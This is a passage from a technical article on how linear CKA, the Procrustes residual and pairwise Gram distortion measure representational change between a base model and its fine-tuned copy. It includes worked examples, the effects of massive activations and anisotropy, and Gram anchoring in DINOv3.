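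Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure is useless for wide layers if no invertible linear map, including one that stretches the representation, can affect it. When a matrix has at least as many columns as rows, an invertible linear map can turn any full-rank matrix into any other of the same size, so the measure gives all of them the same score. For any large language model, a probe set of a few hundred texts produces a matrix with far more columns than rows. Some researchers would prefer such a measure because the next layer's weights could undo any invertible linear map, but a fine-tuned model's later layers will not necessarily undo the stretching.

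### From the RV coefficient to neural networks

Linear CKA is the same quantity as the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier introduced in 1976 to compare two tables of measurements made on the same items. Kornblith and colleagues also equate it with a congruence coefficient that Ledyard Tucker used in 1951 to compare the results of factor analyses.

The name comes from research on kernels, which are functions that score how similar two data points are. In 2002, Cristianini and colleagues proposed kernel alignment, which compares two tables of these scores, and Cortes and colleagues developed a centered version in 2012. "Linear" means the kernel is the inner product, so the table of scores is the Gram matrix.

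The numerator comes from statistics. Gretton and colleagues introduced the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. Its usual estimate, for kernel matrices $K$ and $L$, is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where multiplying by $H$ does the centring. With linear kernels, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every column of $X_0$ and every column of $X_1$. It grows with the scale of the activations, and CKA removes this dependence by dividing by $\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}$.

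Versions of CKA differ in their kernel and HSIC estimator. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* uses 12 names for the versions in five code repositories. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) recommend one of these versions, debiased CKA, for data with few rows and many columns, where the ordinary score is too high even for unrelated random matrices.

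Kornblith and colleagues made CKA popular for neural networks with a test of whether it could match corresponding layers. They trained ten copies of a small image-recognition network from different random starting weights, then used each measure to find the layer of one copy that corresponds to a given layer of another. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for several versions of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a family of measures unaffected by most or all linear maps.

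The advantage largely disappeared in transformers. For encoders trained to translate English into German, linear CKA picked the right layer 74% to 96% of the time, depending on where in the layer the activations came from, and one version of CCA did so 88% to 95% of the time. The test is also of little relevance to fine-tuning, where the corresponding layer is already known. There, the score needs to respond sensibly to small changes in one layer.

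### A few strong directions decide the score

Principal components make this easier to judge. They are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much the points vary along them. With the decomposition $X=U\Sigma V^\top$, column $u_i$ of $U$ records where each of the $n$ rows lies along component $i$, scaled to length 1. The squared singular value $\lambda_i=\sigma_i^2$ is proportional to the variance along that component. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite linear CKA as

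$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i^{(0)}\lambda_j^{(1)}\bigl(u_i^{(0)}\cdot u_j^{(1)}\bigr)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\bigl(\lambda_i^{(0)}\bigr)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\bigl(\lambda_j^{(1)}\bigr)^2}},$$

where the superscripts mark the base and fine-tuned models. The squared inner product is the squared correlation between the positions of the texts along component $i$ of the base model and their positions along component $j$ of the fine-tuned one. Its weight is the product of the two variances. A component with ten times the variance of another therefore counts a hundred times as much when both keep their variance.

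Two changes that each replace half of the variance can get very different linear CKA scores. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and a hundred others have a variance of 1 each, so the strong component holds half of the variance. If fine-tuning leaves the strong component unchanged but replaces the positions along all the others with unrelated ones, the score is $100^2/(100^2+100)\approx0.99$. If it instead replaces the strong component and leaves the hundred weak ones unchanged, the score is $100/(100^2+100)\approx0.01$.

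Kornblith and colleagues justify this weighting by observing that networks trained from different initializations agreed mainly on their largest components. Giving those components more weight therefore helps to identify what the networks share. In networks that sorted images into ten classes, the shared part of the last layer before the output had only about ten dimensions.

A base model and its fine-tuned copy, however, also match in the weak directions before fine-tuning begins, and there is no general reason to expect fine-tuning to damage only the strong ones. Ding and colleagues (2021) found that removing low-variance components can leave CKA almost unchanged even when it makes information harder to read out of the activations.

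### Reading a value close to 1

CKA values for fine-tuned models often lie above 0.9, where they look more reassuring than they should. Divide each centred Gram matrix by its Frobenius norm, so that both have norm 1. Expanding the square of their difference gives

$$\left\|\frac{G_0}{\|G_0\|_F}-\frac{G_1}{\|G_1\|_F}\right\|_F^2=1+1-2\,\mathrm{CKA}=2(1-\mathrm{CKA}).$$

A CKA of 0.98 gives a squared distance of 0.04 and a distance of 0.2, so the two normalised tables differ by 20% of their size.

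| CKA | Relative difference between the tables |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.98 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 45% |
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 0 | 141% |

A relative difference of $\delta$ lowers CKA by only $\delta^2/2$, so small differences barely affect the score. A fall from 1 to 0.99 reflects a larger change in the tables than a further fall from 0.99 to 0.97. Unlike $1-\mathrm{CKA}$, the converted value also obeys the triangle inequality.

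At the MLP output of layer 18, Huang and colleagues report an average CKA of 0.934 for OFT, 0.856 for LoRA and 0.440 for PiSSA. These scores correspond to relative differences of about 36%, 54% and 106%. Each score is an average over several models, so each percentage is an upper limit on that method's average difference. Even the OFT models may therefore have had substantial changes in their Gram matrices, although a CKA of 0.934 seems high.

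The percentages describe whole tables, so they don't show how many pairs of texts changed. The same 20% can come from a slight change in every row or a large change in one.

### Moving a few points

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far the score can fall when only some of the points move. Take a centred set of points, leave a fraction $f$ of them in place, and shift all the others by a distance $t$ in one direction. As $t$ grows, the CKA between the old and new sets approaches

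$$\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{\|m\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt D,\qquad D=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i\lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the points that stayed, and $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of all the original points. $D$ estimates how many dimensions the points effectively occupy and ranges from 1 to the number of columns. The direction of the shift doesn't appear in the formula. With a very large shift, the new Gram matrix depends almost entirely on which points moved, so the score depends only on how well the old Gram matrix matches that grouping.

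A single outlier is a special case with $f=1/n$, because centring removes any common shift, so moving one point is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way. For a point of average length among 10,000, with $D=100$, the limit is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 points haven't moved relative to one another.

Davari and colleagues then tested how much this matters in practice. They drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and slid one cube away from the other. CKA quickly fell below 0.2, although every point kept its position within its own cube. They also took activations for 10,000 images from the last layer before the output of an image classifier, and shifted some of them without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, while one linear classifier still sorted both the original and the shifted activations with more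 than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's activation also lowered CKA sharply, but only when it was moved very far.

They also showed that training can produce almost any pattern of scores. They started with an image classifier that had an accuracy of 85.9% and mapped the CKA between every pair of its layers. They then trained it further to match a chosen map while keeping its original outputs. Accuracy was 85.5% when the chosen map had high similarity between all layers and 85.4% when it had low similarity. It also stayed above 85% when the chosen maps were pictures of a Christmas tree and a carrot. In a network trained towards high similarity, the representations of a group of images from one class had moved far away from the rest, as the theorem would suggest.

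These maps compare layers within one network, and nobody trains a language model to produce a particular CKA score. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications. But their experiments show that CKA can be low even when behaviour has barely changed, so a low score alone does not establish damage.

In a 2026 test, Soares and colleagues moved only 2% of the points in a set, each in its own random direction. They used 1,000 synthetic points and 10,000 activations from an image-recognition transformer. In both cases, CKA fell close to 0 as the displacement grew to many times the average distance between points, even though 98% of the points had not moved. Their own measure is the share of comparisons of the form "A is closer to B than to C" that hold both before and after the move. It stayed at about 94% for the synthetic points. Counting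 comparisons limits the influence of any single point, whereas CKA does not.

### One large token can hide everything else

An outlier present in both models has the opposite effect. Soares and colleagues give an example with two clusters of points. Shuffling the points within one cluster destroys their relations to one another, yet CKA between the original and shuffled points approaches 1 as the gap between the clusters grows.

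One token can take the place of a whole cluster. Take 101 tokens, one with an activation of norm 100 and the others with norm 1. Suppose for simplicity that the 100 small vectors average to zero and are perpendicular to the large one. After centring, the large token accounts for one component with

$$\lambda_1=100^2\cdot\frac{100}{101}\approx9{,}901,$$

and the $\lambda$ values of all the other components add up to 100. Now scramble the small vectors completely, replacing them with new ones that meet the same conditions but have no relation to the old. The numerator of CKA is at least $\lambda_1^2$, because no term in it can be negative. Neither factor of the denominator can exceed $\sqrt{\lambda_1^2+100^2}$. So

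$$\mathrm{CKA}\ge\frac{9{,}901^2}{9{,}901^2+100^2}\approx0.9999.$$

The score would round to 1.000 even with 100 of the 101 tokens scrambled. Converting it to a relative difference doesn't help, since that gives at most 1.4%. The perpendicularity condition matters somewhat. If the small vectors all lay along the same line as the large token's vector, half pointing each way, and all of them reversed direction, CKA would be 0.96. But unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so 1.000 is more realistic.

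Language models do contain such tokens. Researchers call their extreme values massive activations, which usually occur in a few coordinates of a few tokens, often the first token of the text. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced these activations in the model Qwen3-4B to one early layer, whose MLP makes the first token's vector hundreds or thousands of times larger than the others. This vector points in almost the same direction whatever the text. If every 101-token text contains one such token and the large vectors are identical, the calculation above gives the same bound for any number of texts.

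These values then stay in the residual stream for most of the model's depth. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) counts each attention sublayer and each MLP as a separate block, which gives Qwen2.5-7B 56 blocks. Blocks 8 and 10 add the massive activations, and blocks 54 and 55 cancel them. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two components held 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers. CKA squares these variances, so the score for a middle layer of such a model may depend almost entirely on those one or two components.

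Huang and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by reading module outputs instead of the residual stream. According to Sun and colleagues, the values that middle blocks add to the affected coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations already there. But even a hundredth of a massive activation could be large compared with ordinary values, so it would still be worth checking how much of the variance comes from first tokens.

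Averaging over each text's tokens doesn't remove the problem. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged activations and got cosine similarities of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, even random ones. One early token dominated every average, so the analysis had to leave out the first position. Centring helps only if all the texts have the same length. A vector $a$ at the first token contributes $a/T$ to the average of a text with $T$ tokens, so short texts keep more of it than long ones. The strongest component can then mostly reflect text length.

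Fine-tuning could also remove or create a massive activation. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that massive activations appear once the value of a single coordinate is large enough or, in some models, small enough. Suppose all the tokens in the 101-token example are perpendicular to one another. If training shrank the large token to norm 1 and left the others unchanged, CKA would fall to about 0.10. That drop might have little to do with lost ability, because Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the model design without making language modelling worse.

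## Pairwise Gram distortion

Pairwise Gram distortion measures how much fine-tuning changes the cosine similarities between token vectors, relative to the size of those similarities in the base model. It uses only the vectors' directions, so every token has the same weight. In CKA, by contrast, a single token with a very long vector can determine almost the whole score.

### From activations to a table of cosines

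Divide each row of $X_0$ by its own length, so that every row has length 1, and call the result $Z_0$. The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so $C_0=Z_0Z_0^\top$ is an $n\times n$ table of cosines with ones on its diagonal. The same steps turn $X_1$ into $Z_1$ and $C_1$. Huang and colleagues define the distortion as

$$d_{\text{gram}}=\frac{\|C_1-C_0\|_F}{\|C_0\|_F+\epsilon},$$

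where $\epsilon$ is again a tiny constant that the formulas below omit. For the four points used earlier,

$$C_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \|C_0\|_F=\sqrt8.$$

The quarter turn leaves this table unchanged, so its score is 0. Merging two pairs of points changes all four entries of $-1$ to $1$. The difference between the tables has norm 4, so the score is $4/\sqrt8\approx1.41$.

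Dividing the numerator and denominator by $n$ shows that the score is the root-mean-square change in cosine divided by the root-mean-square cosine in the base model. A root-mean-square change of 0.1 therefore gives a score of about 0.1 when the base cosines are all close to 1, but 0.5 when their root-mean-square is 0.2. This dependence on the base cosines may help explain why Huang and colleagues found very low values in the query and key projections.

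The score can exceed 1. If 100 perpendicular vectors all collapse onto one direction, it is $\sqrt{99}\approx9.9$, but if 100 identical vectors spread out until they are perpendicular, it is only 0.99. In general, with $r=\|C_1\|_F/\|C_0\|_F$ and $\kappa$ for the cosine between the two tables,

$$d_{\text{gram}}^2=1+r^2-2r\kappa.$$

Since $\kappa$ can't be negative, $r^2$ is at least $d_{\text{gram}}^2-1$. Huang and colleagues report an average $d_{\text{gram}}$ of 1.598 for PiSSA at the MLP output of layer 9. In at least one of those models, the average squared cosine must therefore have grown by 55% or more, so the tokens' directions had become more concentrated.

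In *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) used the same difference between cosine tables, without the division, to compare 11 separately trained models with about 7 billion parameters each. They found the scores hard to interpret because the scores had no clear upper bound. This score also grows in proportion to the number of texts when the typical change in cosine stays the same.

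### Lengths disappear, but shifts remain

Row scaling removes each token's length separately. Stretching the four points vertically by a factor of 4 gave a Procrustes residual of 1.34 and a CKA of 0.47, but its Gram distortion is 0 because each point keeps its direction from the origin.

Gram distortion is useful when a few token vectors are extremely long. Suppose one vector has length 100 and 100 others have length 1. The short vectors all lie on one line perpendicular to the long one, with 50 pointing each way. If fine-tuning reverses 25 vectors in each group of 50, the new grouping has no relation to the old one. CKA still rounds to 1.000, whereas the Gram distortion is 1.41.

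However, equal weighting counts the direction of a tiny MLP output as much as the direction of a large one. If an MLP adds almost nothing to a token's residual stream, the direction of what it adds hardly affects the later layers.

Huang and colleagues specify centred activations for the Procrustes residual and CKA, but only row normalisation for Gram distortion. If they did not centre the activations for Gram distortion, a shift shared by all tokens affects the score. Moving all four points 10 units to the right does not change the distances between them, so the Procrustes residual is 0 and CKA is 1. But all the points now lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, and the Gram distortion is 1.72, which is higher than the score for merging the pairs.

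Huang and colleagues describe Gram distortion as a measure of non-isometric distortion. This is true only if the representations are centred first, because shifting them all by the same vector is an isometry but can change the uncentred score. The uncentred score can still be informative because it reflects these shared shifts, which the Procrustes residual and linear CKA discard.

### A large component that every vector shares

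A component shared by all activations can also keep the score low when the representations have changed a lot. Suppose every activation is the sum of a common vector $m$ of length 10 and an individual part of length 1. Each activation lies within about 6 degrees of $m$, so the cosine between any two is at least 0.98. Replacing every individual part with an arbitrary new one of length 1 therefore can't change any cosine by more than 0.02. The score can't exceed $0.02/0.98$, or about 0.02, even if the replacement removes everything that distinguished one text from another.

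To see how much centring helps, let half of the individual parts equal a unit vector $u$, perpendicular to $m$, and the other half $-u$. Two activations in the same group have a cosine of 1, and two in different groups have a cosine of $99/101\approx0.98$. Now let fine-tuning reverse the individual parts of half of each group. The uncentred score is

$$d_{\text{gram}}=\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt{100^2+1}}\approx0.014.$$

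Centring first removes $m$ and leaves only $u$ and $-u$, so the cosines are $1$ and $-1$. The score becomes $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, which is 100 times the uncentred score for the same change.

The average cosine in the base model determines how much of the change stays visible. Keeping the two groups but varying the length of $m$ gives these scores:

| Average cosine before centring | Score without centring | Score with centring |
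|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 1.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 1.41 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00014 | 1.41 |

Language models often have such a component. Researchers call the resulting concentration of directions anisotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces the observation to Mu and Viswanath's 2018 work on word vectors, which recommended subtracting the mean and removing the strongest remaining directions. In 2019, Ethayarajh found the same concentration in the layers of early transformers. Anisotropy varies greatly between models. Among six recent models, the token embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model.

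*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations over each question's tokens and notes that the average cosine between unrelated questions can be close to 1 in the lower layers. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case from Mamba, an architecture that summarises the text so far in a running state. The final states for ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999, compared with 0.453 for the averaged token outputs of the same model. The size of the shared component therefore depends on where in a model the vectors come from, and values from the residual stream may not apply to the module outputs that Huang and colleagues use.

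Averaging over tokens makes the problem worse. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's vector as a shared vector plus independent noise. Averaging $T$ tokens leaves the shared vector intact and shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt T$. With the values from their simulation, a shared vector of norm 10 and noise of typical norm 64, their formula gives an expected cosine of about 0.02 between two unrelated tokens and 0.71 between the averages of two unrelated 100-token texts. Real tokens from the same text aren't independent, so the effect will usually be smaller. Each text has the same length before and after fine-tuning, so length alone can't create a difference between the two models, but it can make changes harder to see in long texts than in short ones.

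Two checks show whether a shared component is present. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) uses the average cosine over 5,000 random pairs of activations at each layer as a warning sign. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also divides the length of the mean vector by the mean length of the vectors, which gives a number near 1 when one direction dominates. For the example with $m$ of length 10, this ratio is 0.995. Its square is the average cosine, 0.990, because all the vectors have the same length.

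Centring is the natural remedy for a large shared component, but a very long token vector can make it introduce one. If one token vector among 101 has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, the mean has a length of about 10 and points along the long vector. Subtracting the mean gives every short vector a shared component about ten times its own length. Such long vectors should be left out before the mean is computed.

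Park and colleagues correct the cosines instead of the vectors, subtracting the average cosine $\mu$ between unrelated questions and dividing by $1-\mu$. In the two-group example, this turns cosines of 1 and 0.98 back into $1$ and $-1$, as centring does.

### Variants of the comparison

Klabunde and colleagues describe a general family of such measures in their survey: choose a function that scores the similarity of two vectors, build a table for each model, and take a norm of the difference. The choice of function determines which changes go unnoticed. The four points show how much the details matter:

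| Change | As defined | Centred, then scaled | Centred, lengths kept | Off-diagonal entries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift by 10 units | 1.72 | 0 | 0 | 2.44 |
| Vertical stretch by 4 | 0 | 0 | 3.64 | 0 |
| Two pairs merge | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.17 | 2.00 |

Centring without row scaling compares the ordinary centred Gram matrices, $G_0$ and $G_1$. The result is 0 exactly when the two sets of points differ by an isometry, so this variant fits the idea of non-isometric distortion best. It is closely related to CKA, the cosine between the same two matrices. With $g=\|G_1\|_F/\|G_0\|_F$,

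$$\frac{\|G_1-G_0\|_F^2}{\|G_0\|_F^2}=(1-g)^2+2g(1-\mathrm{CKA}).$$

The variant therefore adds a term for overall growth to what CKA measures. It is very sensitive to growth because inner products grow with the square of length. For example, making every activation 50% longer gives a score of 1.25. Like CKA, it handles tokens with very long activations poorly.

With row scaling, leaving out the diagonal always raises the score, because the diagonal entries are 1 in both tables and add only to the denominator. If the typical cosine between different tokens is 0.1, the score rises by 41% with 101 tokens but only 0.5% with 10,001. Scores that include the diagonal therefore depend on the size of the probe set when the vectors are nearly perpendicular.

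Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares the order of the entries instead of their values. It builds a table of dissimilarities for each system and keeps only the $n(n-1)/2$ entries below the diagonal (*ReSi*, 2024). The score is usually a rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if all pairs have the same order in both.

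*Representational geometry* explains that comparing tables avoids having to match points in a brain scan with units in a computer model. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* recommends rank correlation because a brain scan may distort the underlying dissimilarities nonlinearly, which can change their sizes without changing their order. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* uses it to compare image models with human judgements of similarity. Neither the matching problem nor the distortion arises with a base model and its fine-tuned copy, because their coordinates already correspond and their activations can be read exactly.

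Because RSA uses only the order of the cosines, it detects the regrouping in the two-group example with a large shared component, which Gram distortion barely detects. The rank correlation between the old and new cosines is close to 0 there, even without centring. But if all the cosines are almost equal, slight noise can also reorder them. And if fine-tuning compresses cosines that ranged from 0 to 0.5 into the range from 0.90 to 0.95 without reordering them, the rank correlation stays at 1, although the texts have become much harder to tell apart.

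RSA also depends on the choice of dissimilarity. The vertical stretch reverses the order of the distances between the four points, so RSA is $-1$ with distances, but it is $1$ with cosines.

### Preserving similarities during training

Researchers have also used differences between similarity tables as a training loss. Tung and Mori (2019), in *Similarity-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, used such a loss to train a small image classifier, the student, with guidance from a larger one, the teacher. For each batch of images, they computed the inner products between all pairs of activations in each network's last convolutional layer, scaled each row of both tables to length 1, and penalised the squared difference between the tables. The student's activations could differ from the teacher's in orientation and width, as long as the similarities matched.

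This loss differs slightly from squared Gram distortion because Tung and Mori scaled the rows of the table instead of the activations. The lengths of the activations therefore still have some influence on the loss. Doubling the length of one image's activation doubles its inner products with the other images' activations and quadruples its inner product with itself, and scaling the rows afterwards doesn't fully undo this.

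On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the loss lowered the error of all five students by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points compared with ordinary training, in one case from 8.74% to 7.52%. It beat two other forms of distillation in four of the five cases. Students whose similarities were closer to the teacher's tended to make fewer errors, including students trained with the other methods.

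*DINOv3* (2025) uses a loss that matches the squared numerator of Gram distortion. DINOv3 is a vision model with 6.7 billion parameters that learns from images without labels. It divides each image into small patches and computes a vector for each patch. During long training runs, the model kept getting better at classifying whole images, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at labeling regions within them. At 200,000 steps, a patch's vector had high cosines mainly with those of related patches nearby, but by 600,000 it also had high cosines with those of many irrelevant patches.

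The remedy, called Gram anchoring, takes an earlier checkpoint of the model as a reference. With $X_S$ for the current patch vectors of an image and $X_G$ for the reference vectors, all scaled to length 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Gram}}=\|X_SX_S^\top-X_GX_G^\top\|_F^2.$$

The individual vectors remain "free to move" as long as their similarities stay the same. The researchers added this loss after a million steps, when the damage had already occurred, and region labelling improved within the next 10,000 steps. They then compared several references:

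| Reference checkpoint | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20k region overlap (%) | NYU depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| 200,000 steps | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| 200,000 steps, double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| 100,000 steps, double resolution | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

ImageNet tests whole-image classification, ADE20k tests region labelling, and NYU tests depth estimation, where lower scores are better. Restoring the earlier similarities raised region overlap by 3.3 points and lowered classification accuracy by only 0.2 points. The further 2.1 points came from giving the reference model images at twice the resolution, which improved the target similarities rather than preserving old ones. Using a reference model from a million steps into training made the results worse because its similarities had already degraded.

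This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened on the similarities and the lost ability returned. However, it comes from a vision model, in tasks that depend directly on how patches relate to one another. Following instructions or recalling facts may depend less on the similarities between tokens.

*HERO* (2026) applied the same loss to a model for microscope images of tissue, using a checkpoint from before the decline as the reference. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), anchoring a medium-sized model to a reference from an older type of model made it much better at matching corresponding patches across different views. Anchoring a larger model didn't consistently improve matching, but it made information about the patches' appearance easier to read from the deep layers.

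The loss constrains only pairs of patches within the same view, so it does not directly keep patches consistent across views. Gram distortion has the same limitation if an analyst computes a separate table for each text. Each text's vectors could then rotate differently, which would change the relations between texts but still give a score of 0.

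## Where the three measures agree and disagree

The same change to a model's activations can leave one measure at its "no change" value and move another a long way. The table gives all three measures, as defined by Huang and colleagues, for five changes to the four points used earlier, $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The "no change" value is 0 for the Procrustes residual and Gram distortion, and 1 for linear CKA.

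| Change to the four points | Procrustes residual | Linear CKA | Gram distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Growth by a factor of 1.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Shift by $(3,0)$ | 0 | 1 | 1.65 |
| Second coordinate doubled | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Shear, $(x,y)\to(x+y,\,y)$ | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

### How each value arises

The quarter turn preserves every length and angle, so a rotation undoes it completely and both kinds of similarity table stay the same.

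If fine-tuning multiplies every vector by 1.5, each point moves by half its original length. No rotation can undo this, so it adds to the Procrustes residual. Linear CKA and Gram distortion don't change, because CKA ignores overall scale and Gram distortion ignores the length of each vector.

Centring removes the shift's effect on the residual and CKA, but the shift still affects Gram distortion because it moves all four points to the right of the origin, which changes the cosines between them. The cosine between the first two points goes from $-1$ to 1, the cosine between the last two goes from $-1$ to 0.8, and the other four cosines go from 0 to 0.95.

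Doubling the second coordinate moves the last two points to $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$. The matrix $M=X_1^\top X_0$ then has singular values 8 and 4, and the squared norm of the points rises from 10 to 16. The smallest squared error is $10+16-2(8+4)=2$, so the residual is $\sqrt{2/10}\approx0.45$. CKA is $(8^2+4^2)/\sqrt{68\cdot128}\approx0.86$. Gram distortion is 0 because the two points only move outwards along the line they already lie on.

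The shear is the only one of the five changes that affects all three measures. It moves $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ to $(-1,-1)$. The singular values of $M$ are now about 8.26 and 1.94, so the smallest squared error is $10+12-2(10.20)\approx1.60$ and the residual is 0.40. The squares of the singular values add up to 72, so CKA is $72/\sqrt{68\cdot112}\approx0.83$. The two pairs of points were on perpendicular lines that now cross at 45 degrees, so four of the six cosines change from 0 to 0.71 or $-0.71$.

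### What each measure cannot see

The Procrustes residual is unaffected only by isometries (rotations, reflections and shifts). CKA is unaffected by isometries and by uniform scaling. Gram distortion is unaffected by rotations, reflections and changes in the lengths of individual vectors, but it does respond to a shift applied to all vectors. The quarter turn is therefore the only change in the table for which all three measures show no change. A residual of exactly 0 also guarantees a CKA of exactly 1, but CKA can be 1 after any amount of uniform growth.

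The zero for the doubled coordinate depends on where the points lie. If we rotate the four points by 45 degrees and then double their second coordinate, the residual is 0.66, CKA is 0.92 and Gram distortion is 0.60. After the rotation, none of the points lies on an axis, so the stretch changes their directions as well as their lengths.

The turned points also show that the residual and CKA can rank two changes in opposite orders. The stretch gives a larger residual for the turned points (0.66) than for the original ones (0.45), but it also gives a higher CKA (0.92 against 0.86), which indicates a smaller change. Most of the disagreement arises because the stretch enlarges the turned points by 58% overall and the original ones by only 26%, and CKA is unaffected by overall scale.

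### The Procrustes distance between activations is a distance between Gram matrices

The residual and CKA look like different kinds of comparison, since one involves rotating activations and the other involves comparing tables. But *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* proves that the undivided Procrustes error between two sets of centred activations equals the Bures distance between their Gram matrices. Physicists use the Bures distance to tell quantum states apart. Its square is

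$$B(G_0,G_1)^2=\operatorname{tr}G_0+\operatorname{tr}G_1-2\operatorname{tr}\Bigl[\bigl(G_0^{1/2}\,G_1\,G_0^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\Bigr],$$

where $G^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix, with no negative eigenvalues, whose square is $G$.

The first two terms are $\|X_0\|_F^2$ and $\|X_1\|_F^2$, as in the Procrustes formula. We still need to show that the last trace equals the nuclear norm of $X_1^\top X_0$. With $X_0=U\Sigma V^\top$, the square root of $G_0$ is $U\Sigma U^\top$. Let $A=G_0^{1/2}X_1=U\Sigma U^\top X_1$. The matrix inside the outer square root is $AA^\top$, so the trace of its square root is the sum of the singular values of $A$. The product $X_0^\top X_1=V\Sigma U^\top X_1$ differs from $A$ only in starting with $V$ instead of $U$. Since $U$ and $V$ both have orthonormal columns, the two products have the same singular values, whose sum is the nuclear norm.

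The Procrustes residual and linear CKA can both be computed from the two centred Gram matrices, so the rotation step in Procrustes can't explain why they disagree. They differ only because CKA ignores changes in overall scale and because the two measures weight high- and low-variance directions differently.

### Adding singular values or adding their squares

Let $\sigma_k$ be the singular values of $M$, and recall that $\rho$ is the cosine between $X_0$ and the best-rotated $X_1$. Then

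$$\rho^2=\frac{\bigl(\sum_k\sigma_k\bigr)^2}{\operatorname{tr}G_0\,\operatorname{tr}G_1},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}{\|G_0\|_F\,\|G_1\|_F}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives an exact relation:

$$\rho^2=\mathrm{CKA}\cdot\frac{E}{\sqrt{D_0D_1}},\qquad E=\frac{\bigl(\sum_k\sigma_k\bigr)^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}.$$

$D_0$ and $D_1$ are the effective numbers of dimensions in the base and fine-tuned activations, calculated like the $D$ in the formula of Davari and colleagues. $E$ does the same for the structure that the two models share. Each of these numbers is at least 1 and at most the rank of its matrix, which is the number of nonzero singular values. Inserting the extreme values gives the bounds in the duality paper, with $r_0$ and $r_1$ for the ranks of the two Gram matrices:

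$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{r_0r_1}}\;\le\;\rho^2\;\le\;\min(r_0,r_1)\cdot\mathrm{CKA}.$$

These bounds are very loose for language models. Centred activations for 290 texts can have a rank of 289, and a CKA of 0.99 then allows any $\rho$ from 0.06 to 1. The paper also compares the two scores on randomly generated pairs of matrices. It reports that they can differ two- to three-fold and advises against expecting them to behave alike in practice. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) compares several measures of this kind and also concludes that the nuclear norm in the Procrustes distance is "not directly comparable" with the terms in the other measures.

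An earlier example shows how much CKA and the Procrustes residual can disagree. One direction has a variance of 100 and a hundred others have a variance of 1 each, so the strong direction accounts for half the total variance of 200. Suppose fine-tuning keeps the strong direction and replaces all the weak ones with unrelated directions of the same variance. CKA is still 0.99, but the Procrustes residual is large. The only nonzero singular value of $M$ is 100, so $\rho=100/200=0.5$ and the residual is $\sqrt{2-2(0.5)}=1.0$.

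If fine-tuning instead replaces the strong direction and keeps the weak ones, $M$ has a hundred singular values of 1. These also add up to 100, so the residual is again 1.0, but CKA falls to 0.01.

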